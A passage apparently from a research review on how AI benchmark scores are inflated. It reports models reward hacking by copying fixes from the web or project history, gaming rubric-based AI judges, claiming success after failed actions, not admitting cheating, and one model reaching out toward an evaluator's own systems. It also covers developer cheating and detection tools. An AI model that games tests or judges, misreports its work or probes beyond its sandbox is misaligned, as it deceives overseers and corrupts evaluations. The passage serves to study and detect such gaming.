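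The benchmark's harness did all of this automatically, and the model only filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader had a separate fault. It checked the format of the submission and the agent's description of its own work, so invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct ones.

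The team then tested seven models on one task with five variations, changing the harness and the grader separately and together. The new grader compared the submitted records with the true ones.

| | Harness makes the decisions | Model makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader | All seven models score 0.987 | Scores from 0.000 to 0.948 |
| Grader that checks the records | All seven models score 1.000 | Scores from 0.000 to 1.000 |

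Both the harness and the grader had to be fixed. While the harness was doing the task itself, all seven models submitted identical files, so a better grader made no difference to the ranking. When only the harness was changed, the original grader still gave Llama 3.3 an average of 0.523 for submissions that contained no correct records.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a score is evidence about a model only if the model, rather than the harness, makes the decisions the benchmark claims to test. Otherwise, the publisher should present it as a score for the whole system. By this rule, Astra's 99.9% is still evidence about Astra if ARC-AGI-3 tests exploring, setting goals and planning, since the adapter does none of these. Much of the disagreement about Astra is over whether the benchmark also tests deciding what to remember. If it does, only the standard score is evidence about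 the model.

A minimal harness can also make a test harder in ways that have little to do with the test's purpose. Llama 3.3 collected about 83% of the trade records when a harness handled the mechanical steps, but submitted none when it had to write out the whole set itself. Its score of zero therefore reflects trouble submitting the records more than poor decisions about failed requests.

ComtradeBench is an extreme case, and evidence from other benchmarks is weaker. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in each of the four harnesses supplied with it. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or 4 tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. But each model attempted the 15 tasks only once per harness, and the differences were not statistically significant.

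The CORE-Bench results on HAL, Princeton University's leaderboard, are a clearer example. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The HAL team reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in the team's older harness, CORE-Agent. It scored 77.8% in the new harness, and correcting the grading by hand raised this to 95.5% with no change to the model or the harness. A reader who had seen only the older result would have seriously underestimated the model.

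Leaderboards often vary the model and the harness together. On HAL's list, the best entry using the CORE-Agent harness is Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 51.1% at a cost of $412. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored about 27 points higher and cost $87. Those two entries don't show how much of the improvement or the saving is due to the newer model. Ties can mislead in the same way. On τ-bench's airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in HAL's general-purpose harness and o4-mini in a simpler tool-calling harness both scored 56.0%, which doesn't show that the models are equally good.

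### The launch tables of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models within a few days of each other, each with a table comparing its model with the others. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these tables combine results from several sources. The four new models scored between 67.4% and 75.4% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. Google also copied a score for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from Anthropic's announcement.

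Marie does not object to reusing a published score if the source is named and the procedure is the same. But a developer may test its new model with the latest harness and carefully chosen settings, then compare the score with older or less carefully tuned results for its rivals. The tables give some surprisingly different scores for the same model on what appears to be the same benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
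|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

OpenAI's footnotes explain part of the difference in the first row. OpenAI used a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works offline and kept the official settings, whereas Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. Meta's AutomationBench scores are roughly double the others for both models, so its procedure must have differed substantially. Opus 5 is ahead of Sol in all three tables, but comparing one model's score from Meta with the other's from Anthropic could reverse that order or exaggerate the gap.

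OpenAI's other footnotes describe more of the small choices behind the scores in one table. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unnecessary complexity and write "clean, mergeable code". It took this from the instructions it uses in Codex and did not optimise it for the test. Astra led Sol by 3.9 points on the extended version, and some of that lead may come from the instruction. On ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for both of its models to measure their abilities more fully. That makes sense for judging how dangerous a model might be, because a low score caused by a poor setup would be falsely reassuring, but it makes comparison with other companies' models less exact.

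The footnotes also weaken the claim that developers test what customers get. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning effort. It ran the models in a research environment or through its API (the interface for programmers), which can behave slightly differently from ChatGPT. A customer who uses the API without retained reasoning and compaction may get results closer to those from the standard harness than to those in the launch table.

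### Internal benchmarks

Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark with another harness, but eight of the 40 rows in OpenAI's Astra table are for benchmarks or variants labelled "internal". These cover safety as well as work such as design, data science and database migration. On the migration tasks, Astra scored 63.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the tasks or how it set up Anthropic's model, so outsiders cannot judge whether the six-point lead is due to the model, the harness or the selection of tasks.

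Companies can have good reasons to build private benchmarks. OpenAI worried that its models had seen old software vulnerabilities in training, so it built a hacking test from 20 vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. It described this test reasonably well, including a flaw in the comparison. Astra scores 39.0% and Sol 5.5% in the table, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that a 300-turn limit held Sol back and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. Readers can use that information to correct the comparison.

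The internal hallucination benchmark is much less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra made misleading claims about its own capabilities in 4.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for Sol. TNW cites two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found that OpenAI's safety documentation didn't give the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points with 500 independent items but 2.8 points with 50, in which case the difference between the two models might be chance.

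Readers also can't tell which edits to such a score are corrections. TNW, citing a Fortune investigation, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because developers are still adjusting the model, the harness and the grading. Chen suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. That would take little effort and would be most useful for internal benchmarks, which nobody else can rerun.

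### A fair comparison and a better experiment

A fair comparison needs two scores for each model, one from a shared harness and one from the developer's recommended settings. Those settings should include only features that any customer can use and that weren't built for the benchmark. All scores should use the same tasks, grader, budget and number of runs. Each developer should have a chance to check the settings others use for its model, since OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 concerned two settings that an outside tester could easily overlook. If a table can show only one score per model, all the scores should follow the same harness policy.

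Even two good scores for one model aren't enough to separate its contribution from the harness's. To do that, a tester has to run at least two models in the same two harnesses. ARC Prize and OpenAI have published three of the four results needed for this comparison between Sol and Astra on the semi-private games.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not published |
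| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the model first and then the harness splits the 92.1-point gap between 7.8% and 99.9% into 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points for the model and 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 for the harness. Changing the harness first could give a different split, but calculating it requires Sol's score with the adapter, which is missing. If the adapter raised Sol's score by 25 points, as OpenAI's settings did on the public games, Sol would score 32.8%. The harness would then contribute 25 points and the model 67.1. On that assumption, the newer model accounts for between 60% and 73% of the gap, depending on the order.

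The two answers differ because a harness can help one model more than another. In the December results, moving from the standard harness to an adapter added 16.5 points for Claude Fable 5.2, 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 47.7 for Gemini 4 Argon. Subtracting a single "harness effect" from every score would therefore be wrong. The gains are also hard to compare because scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 81.2% can gain at most 18.8 points.

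The experiment should repeat every combination several times on the same tasks and report the model's effect separately for each harness. It should also switch on retained reasoning and compaction one at a time, because OpenAI's 38.3% reflects both. For models from the same company, the experiment would need little more than money and access to the older model.

Comparisons between companies are harder, because an outsider can't transfer OpenAI's hidden reasoning to a Google model. Gemini's large gain might mean that Google's adapter is unusually good or that Gemini is poor at keeping its own notes. A third harness that works with any model could help distinguish these explanations. One such harness, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, whom Faisal names as winners of ARC Prize's 2026 paper award, gives a model the complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code.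 If Gemini caught up with the other models using that harness, its low standard score would probably reflect weak note-taking. If it stayed well behind, Google's adapter would probably account for more of the 97.5%.

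## How often are published scores gamed, and by whom?

A harness can raise a model's score by preserving its reasoning or by giving it the answers. In spring 2026, auditors found that the top-ranked agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had read correct answers from a file that its harness loaded. Developers are only one cause of inflated scores, and each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
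|---|---|---|
| The developer or its harness supplies answers or changes the test conditions | Solutions stored inside the agent | Remove the submission |
| The model finds a shortcut without prompting | Copying the real fix from the web | Fail the run and close the shortcut |
| Someone makes an honest mistake in the setup | Using an outdated copy of the test environment | Correct the mistake and run the test again |

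The cause of gaming hardly matters when deciding whether a score is valid. CAISI counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. The response, however, should depend heavily on the cause. Blocking a website won't stop a developer from hiding answers in a harness, and banning a developer because its model searched the web would be harsh. Causes can also combine, since a setup mistake often creates the shortcut that a model then takes.

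### Answers in the harness

DebugML, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in April 2026 that it had found cheating in at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks, including the top three on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It searched thousands of run records with a system called Meerkat, which Stein, Brown and colleagues describe in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*.

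An auditor tells Meerkat in ordinary language what agents must not do. Meerkat then groups similar run records, and combines those groups into larger ones. An AI agent uses these groups to decide where to look. It can pass quickly over groups that seem harmless, read suspicious ones closely and compare related runs. It then scores how likely each run is to be part of a violation. Comparing runs helps because a single run may look innocent. An agent that immediately writes the right answer might know the subject well, but that explanation is less plausible if it skips the work and credits the same "guidelines" in five runs out of five.

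Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on collections of 100 coding runs into which they had mixed a few known cases of cheating. They measured average precision, which reflects how well a method ranks cheating runs above honest ones. With one model, Meerkat scored 0.89, compared with 0.79 for an AI judge that read each run separately. On a second dataset, Meerkat did slightly worse than the judge, at 0.48 against 0.52. The runs it flags are therefore only suspected of cheating, and the researchers manually checked the incidents they reported.

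Researchers audited 1,264 successful runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Of these, 364 came from ForgeCode, then in first place with 81.8%, and 900 came from six other high-scoring harnesses. ForgeCode's harness loaded an instruction file that was not part of the benchmark. The researchers confirmed that agents took answers from this file in nine runs, on two tasks. In the other six harnesses, they found one attempt to cheat, which failed.

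It is uncertain how much this raised ForgeCode's score, but the records firmly support a reduction of two points and make a larger one plausible. ForgeCode passed 364 of 445 attempts, so counting the nine confirmed runs as failures would lower its score from 81.8% to 79.8%. But 110 of the passing runs mentioned the file or "project guidelines". When Stein and colleagues replaced those runs with results from the next-best submission using the same model, the score fell to 71.7%, which would have put ForgeCode in 14th place. That correction treats all help from the file as illegitimate, although in many runs the file seems to have contained ordinary advice, such as how to install software. The replacement results are also weak evidence, since the examples the researchers list have only one attempt per task.

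Terminal-Bench has published its own account of ForgeCode and two other agents.

| Agent | What the maintainers found | Developer's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, from OpenBlock (Terminal-Bench 1.0) | Changed time limits | It did not know that this was cheating | OpenBlock resubmitted |
| OB-1, from OpenBlock | Encrypted solutions stored in the agent's program | Public apology | Removed |
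| Pilot, from QuantFlow | Each task's test files uploaded with the agent | An accident in adapting its automated testing code | Removed and invited to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | The agent downloaded solutions and put them in its instruction file | None reported | Affected runs rescored to zero |

QuantFlow's explanation is believable, because a developer could easily copy a folder of tests by accident. It is much harder to encrypt a set of solutions by accident, since people usually encrypt things to hide them.

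Stein and colleagues call the ForgeCode case developer cheating, while Terminal-Bench describes an agent that fetched solutions from the internet. One of the files contained a note that an earlier run had failed, along with the answer the grader expected. An agent attempting the task for the first time would not normally know this, though it might have found a record of the failed run online. Determining which account is right would require the files themselves, which Stein and colleagues believe are unpublished.

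Under Terminal-Bench's new rules, a run scores zero if the model exploited a loophole, which the maintainers call reward hacking. If a submitter alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, which they call cheating, the maintainers remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organisation may return. Developers must submit records of every passing run. An AI judge will check them all for reward hacking, and submitters can contest its findings. The maintainers also plan to release the judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting them.

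These rules handle gaming by models better than gaming by developers. The judge can check only what is in the record, which did not always include ForgeCode's instruction file. Requiring developers to also submit the harness's complete instructions would help. Releasing the judge is fair to honest developers, but a dishonest one could keep adjusting an agent until the judge no longer flagged it.

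Developers might also cheat without knowing it, because AI agents now write much of the software around models. *Chasing the Public Score* describes 1,326 sessions in which users repeatedly pressed one of 13 coding agents to raise a score on public test data. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answers in that data within ten rounds. Developers who keep telling a coding agent to improve a harness's benchmark score could end up with a harness that contains answers. Nobody has shown that this happened on Terminal-Bench, and developers would still be responsible for checking what they submitted.

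### How much a shortcut adds

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much a shortcut adds to an agent's score. Their audit method, HackDetect, checks whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A program picks out suspicious events in the run record, an AI judge assesses each one, and further checks confirm that the evidence the judge cites exists. HackDetect does not count cases where an agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it.

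Where they have a suitable comparison, Shao and colleagues calculate what they call the Mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score obtained with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it, for example after someone has repaired the test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between them ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 across the five cases. The largest gap came from a faulty grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest came from Frontier Science, which asks research questions based on published papers. Answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, while the rest averaged 0.403. Some of that difference may reflect the agents' ability at the task rather than the benefit of finding the paper.

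These cases show how severe a flaw can be, but not how inflated a benchmark's scores are overall. That depends on the share of runs that used a shortcut, multiplied by the average gap in those runs between the score with the shortcut and the score the agent would have earned without it. If an agent copies an answer it could have worked out for itself, the gap is zero.

The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 shows how large the difference between the two can be. Older versions of SWE-bench let agents see the project history from after the bug report, including the real fix, which they could copy.

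IQuestLab first announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its IQuest-Coder-V1 model. Researchers then found that 24.4% of the runs had copied the answer from the project history, according to *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*. The technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1* explains that the cause was an outdated set of test environments. IQuestLab repeated the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, which now appears with the run records on its project page, also titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*.

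The model copied in 122 of 500 runs (24.4%), but the score fell by only 5.2 points, or 26 tasks. If all 122 copied runs had passed and nothing else changed, the model could solve roughly four out of five of those tasks without copying. Subtracting every copied run would have given a score of 57.0%, which is far too low. The estimate is rough because two tests of the same model without copying can easily differ by a point or two.

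This looks like an honest mistake that a model then exploited. The loophole had done little harm with earlier models. When CAISI searched its records in 2025, it found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later project history on SWE-bench Verified, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

### Cursor's study of copied fixes

Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, found the same kind of copying on a larger scale. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and had taken it from the project history in 9%. Among the runs that passed, the agent had retrieved the fix in 63%.

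Cursor then deleted the history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Retrieved fixes had accounted for 63% of Opus 4.8's original score, or about 55 points. It lost only 14 points, which suggests that the model could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving a fix. That share is close to the estimate for IQuest-Coder-V1.

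Such a loss matters most in a ranking, because some models lose more than others. Jain gives scores for 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses bugs from projects in several programming languages. Four of them show how the order changed.

| Model and effort | Standard test | Restricted test | Rank, standard | Rank, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
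| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

Composer 2.5 fell from the middle of the list to the bottom, and Opus 4.6 rose seven places although its score hardly changed. A buyer who relied on the standard test would have chosen Composer over a model that did better when neither could look up the answer.

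The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation, so the drops may not be entirely due to copying. The drops also depend on the instructions, since agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor has some interest in criticising public benchmarks because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code. But it reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the result more credible.

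The project-history loophole persisted partly because testers keep their own copies of benchmarks. The SWE-bench team had removed the later history from its official environments, but Cursor and IQuestLab used older copies. The AI company Poolside discovered the flaw when the score of a model in training jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64% on SWE-Bench Pro. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that Poolside then found the same problem in several related benchmarks. Deleting the history did not end the copying, because the model searched for the fixes online. Telling the model not to cheat reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

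Poolside checked its agent benchmark runs for reward hacking before publishing its scores. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four of its agent benchmarks were vulnerable to some degree. Poolside ran repaired versions, reviewed the runs with an AI judge and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking. That finding rests only on the company's own account, but other developers could follow the same procedure.

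### Why the rates differ so much

Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, has compared successive models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs across 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They counted a violation only when the record showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly (or that the act was deceptive in itself), and that the behaviour was relevant to the grade. The violation rates below are for SWE-Bench Pro, as a share of the tasks each model passed.

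| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

A task counts as a violation if the model cheated in any passing attempt, so the rates may be higher than the share of individual runs that involved cheating. The test conditions, including internet access, also varied between groups. And a model that stops cheating may fail the task, which removes that task from the calculation. Luo and colleagues checked this effect by comparing the two Fable models on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Fable 5 cheated on 67% of them and Fable 5.1 on 11%, so most of the improvement remained. The improvement could come from better training or from different test conditions, and the study can't separate the two. Either way, the recent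 results are a reason not to assume that each new model will cheat more than the last.

The rate of gaming depends on the benchmark at least as much as on the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks do not come from old public bug reports, Luo and colleagues found violations on 1.5% of the tasks that Fable 5 passed and 12.8% of those that GPT-5.6 Sol passed. They also cite earlier research in which OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on the RE-Bench benchmark and 0.7% on HCAST. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* cites the testing organisation METR for a rate of more than 30% of "evaluation runs" but does not name a benchmark, so a reader could easily take that for o3's normal rate of cheating.

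HackDetect's results vary just as widely. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, by their count, and these benchmarks fall into very different groups.

| Runs audited | Number | Runs with a finding | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science, passing runs only | 494 | 331 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab (research and optimisation tasks) | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| Five benchmarks, runs already under suspicion | 478 | 55 | 11.5% |
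| Four other public benchmarks | 396 | 18 | 4.5% |
| Internal test suites | 981 | 3 | 0.3% |

These add up to 431 findings, or 18% of the runs, but that average means little because three-quarters of the findings come from Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. HackDetect counts this as a finding even if the rules allowed searching, because the question was supposed to test reasoning. The rate for the suspicious runs overstates the rate for their benchmarks as a whole, since the team chose those runs for looking suspicious.

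### Attempts and successes

Government testers report many more attempts to cheat than successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking exercises, with 475 runs each, without telling them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

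AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes these rates as lower bounds, because AISI's AI monitor can miss cases. The rates don't measure how much AISI's published scores are inflated. Staff read the records before publication, and as far as AISI knows, no successful cheating has got into its results. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods have a large influence. By contrast, Cursor, which studied a different kind of task, found that newer models gained more from copying.

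Testers can't just ask a model whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In one case, a setup mistake led to something more serious than a bad score. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage.

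CAISI's older records show a similar difference between attempts and successes. On the Cybench hacking puzzles, all 14 models tried to guess an answer on at least one task, and none of the guesses was correct. CAISI confirmed only four runs that passed with an answer or walkthrough from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

Stein and colleagues used Meerkat to search public Cybench records, which included newer models, and found 16 cheating runs among 464 successes, or 3.4%. They describe this as about four times more prevalent than earlier work had estimated. But they are comparing 16 cases with CAISI's four, from different collections of runs, so this doesn't show that the rate is four times as high. Their review also shows why flagged runs should be checked by hand. Of the 36 runs they list as possible cases, 16 had cheated successfully, 11 had tried to cheat but then solved the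 task honestly, and the software had wrongly flagged the other nine.

### What a typical score might contain

None of these studies took a random sample of published scores. Auditors tend to examine the top of a leaderboard, benchmarks with known flaws and runs that already look suspicious, which probably raises the rates of gaming they find. They also need run records, so they can't examine developers who publish only a score. Those developers could be more or less honest than the rest.

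Missed cases, by contrast, lower the estimates. Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand and found that HackDetect had caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent copied its source. It had also flagged two honest runs. If the full set had the same error rates, the true share of copied answers would be about 82% instead of 67%. Human reviewers can also disagree about what counts, as two members of Luo's team did on five of the 39 passes they independently judged for legitimacy.

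When estimating how common cheating by developers is, the number of harnesses audited matters more than the number of runs. An audit of 900 runs from six Terminal-Bench harnesses found no successful cheating, which is reassuring about those six. But even if they were a random sample and the audit missed nothing, the result would be compatible with cheating in up to 39% of such harnesses, at the 95% confidence level. The confirmed incidents show that developers can reach first place on a major leaderboard by cheating, but not that such cheating is common.

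The evidence about models is stronger, at least for coding. When a benchmark is built from old public bugs and the test lets models find the fixes, the scores of some 2026 models could easily be 5 to 20 points too high. The same test might inflate another model's score by less than a point. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores should be largely free of this problem, because it blocks internet access and deletes each repository's later history.

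Honest mistakes may affect more scores than either kind of cheating, because every agent tested on SWE-Bench Pro is given the broken tasks that OpenAI found in it.

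## How scoring rubrics and AI judges are gamed

Most of the evidence on gaming comes from coding, where automated tests determine whether a run passed. Such tests can't grade a research report or medical advice, because good answers can differ and each must be accurate, complete and clear. Evaluators therefore grade open-ended work with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Having experts grade thousands of answers would cost too much, so an AI judge usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

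The rubric often comes from an outside evaluator. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark with about 21,400 research questions from 75 fields and an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Developers report their agents' scores on such benchmarks. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) covers three outside benchmarks, whose judges include OpenAI and Google models, and one benchmark the developer built. A developer can't choose an outside rubric's criteria to suit its own agent, but if the rubric is published, the developer can see exactly what earns points.

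### How a rubric score is computed

The judge marks each criterion k as met (sₖ = 1) or not met (sₖ = 0). With wₖ as the criterion's weight, the score is

score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

An invented ten-point rubric for research reports shows what can go wrong.

| Criterion | Points available | Well-formed report, wrong conclusion | Bare correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right conclusion | 4 | 0 | 4 |
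| Cites sources | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Has the expected sections | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| States a limitation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The judge applied the rubric correctly. The wrong report scores higher because six of the ten points are for form. An agent that always gets the form right but reaches the right conclusion only half the time averages 8 points, while an agent that always reaches the right conclusion but never earns the points for form gets 4.

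Rubrics can also penalise faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which an answer earns a fault's weight by avoiding it. Adding a four-point penalty for a false conclusion would bring the total to 14. The bare correct answer would then score 8/14 (57%) and rank above the wrong report, at 6/14 (43%), but an empty reply would score 4/14 (29%) because it contains no false conclusion. A simpler fix is to cap the score of any report with a wrong conclusion, provided the judge can tell that it is wrong.

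### Where undeserved points come from

A rubric can pass a wrong answer if it leaves out something important or its criteria are vague. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. An AI-written rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks. Another rubric asked for a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition had to contain, and a wrong definition passed.

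Other criteria use proxies that are easy to check, such as length for thoroughness, the number of citations for good evidence, or a sentence saying that the agent checked its figures for an actual check. The LongCat report points out that even the number of citations that support their claims depends on the answer's length. The report uses DeepResearchBench but omits the results of that benchmark's separate test of whether cited sources support the claims. Form also seems easier than substance for current agents. *DEER* (2025), which grades research reports on 101 fixed criteria, found that agents did well on structure and style but often fell short of what experts require.

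AI judges add errors of their own. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) classified judges' mistakes in comparing research reports. In 63.5% of these mistakes, the judge relied on qualities outside the rubric. In 7.7%, it overlooked missing or invented references, and in another 7.7%, it mistook length and tidy formatting for depth. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to software with passwords written into its code. The software also discarded every error without reporting it, which the judge praised as defensive programming.

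A judge scoring an agent may also accept the agent's own account of what it did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only agents' written reasoning, not their actions, which made judges substantially more likely to rule that the agents had succeeded. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists related weaknesses, such as preferring longer run records whether or not the extra steps helped, and missing calls to tools that don't exist.

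*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) examines how often judges pass failed runs, which it calls over-crediting. In one run, an airline's booking tool returned an error saying that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that it had booked the flight. A judge with a general-purpose rubric passed the run. The researchers used runs with known outcomes to develop a more specific rubric, then tried both rubrics on 62 runs from τ-bench. Of the 52 runs that had failed, the judge passed nine with the general rubric and six with the new one. This is a reduction of one third, although the abstract describes it as roughly half as many, and the overall difference between the two judges was not statistically significant.

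Both judges were poor, though their totals don't show it. Ten of the 62 runs (16%) had actually succeeded. The judge with the general rubric passed 11 (18%), but nine of those were failures, and it rejected eight of the ten real successes. A published success rate can therefore be nearly right even when the judge is wrong about most of the runs it passed. The judge in this study was a small model. A stronger one would probably do better, but only a comparison with the true outcomes would show that.

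### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Suppose a report deserves 50 points out of 100. An AI judge adds 10 points for the formatting, and its score also varies randomly by a few points each time. Averaging many gradings would remove most of this noise but not the 10-point bias, so the result would still be about 60. A developer can exploit the noise mainly by trying repeatedly and keeping the best result. The bias is more useful because an agent can learn to produce whatever the judge overvalues. An agent is gaming the judge when the bias in its scores rises but the true quality of its work does not.

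Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they compare scores from two judges. One is cheap enough to grade every answer during training, and the other is stronger but used only for occasional checks. Researchers measure the gap by subtracting the stronger judge's score from the training judge's score for the same answers. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score falls, the model is probably learning to exploit flaws in the training judge's scoring. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so the gap is only an estimate of the undeserved points.

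### What happens when a model trains against a rubric

In rubric-based training, a model writes several answers to each question, an AI judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Wang, Hao and colleagues added a known bias to this process. A second judge gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with one of four features: particular words, a set format, a blessing, or praise of the answer itself. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two datasets.

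The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It began exploiting a feature sooner when good answers already tended to have it. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. But on Arena-Hard, which also relies on an AI judge, a model trained on the other dataset with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained normally. Scores from a second AI judge may therefore not reveal the problem. Because the researchers chose the biases and the size of the bonus, the experiment shows how gaming develops but not how often it happens with ordinary judges.

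Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. At regular intervals, they measured the share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

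In a test before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. That agreement rate was a poor guide to what would happen once a model was learning from the judge's mistakes. The two judges made the same kinds of error, but the weaker one made them about seven times as often. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer merely implied, or accepted text that was only roughly on topic.

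A more accurate judge did not make up for a bad rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% for avoiding faults or being correct. The researchers can't be sure that this imbalance caused the decline, but the same weakness lets the wrong report win in the ten-point example.

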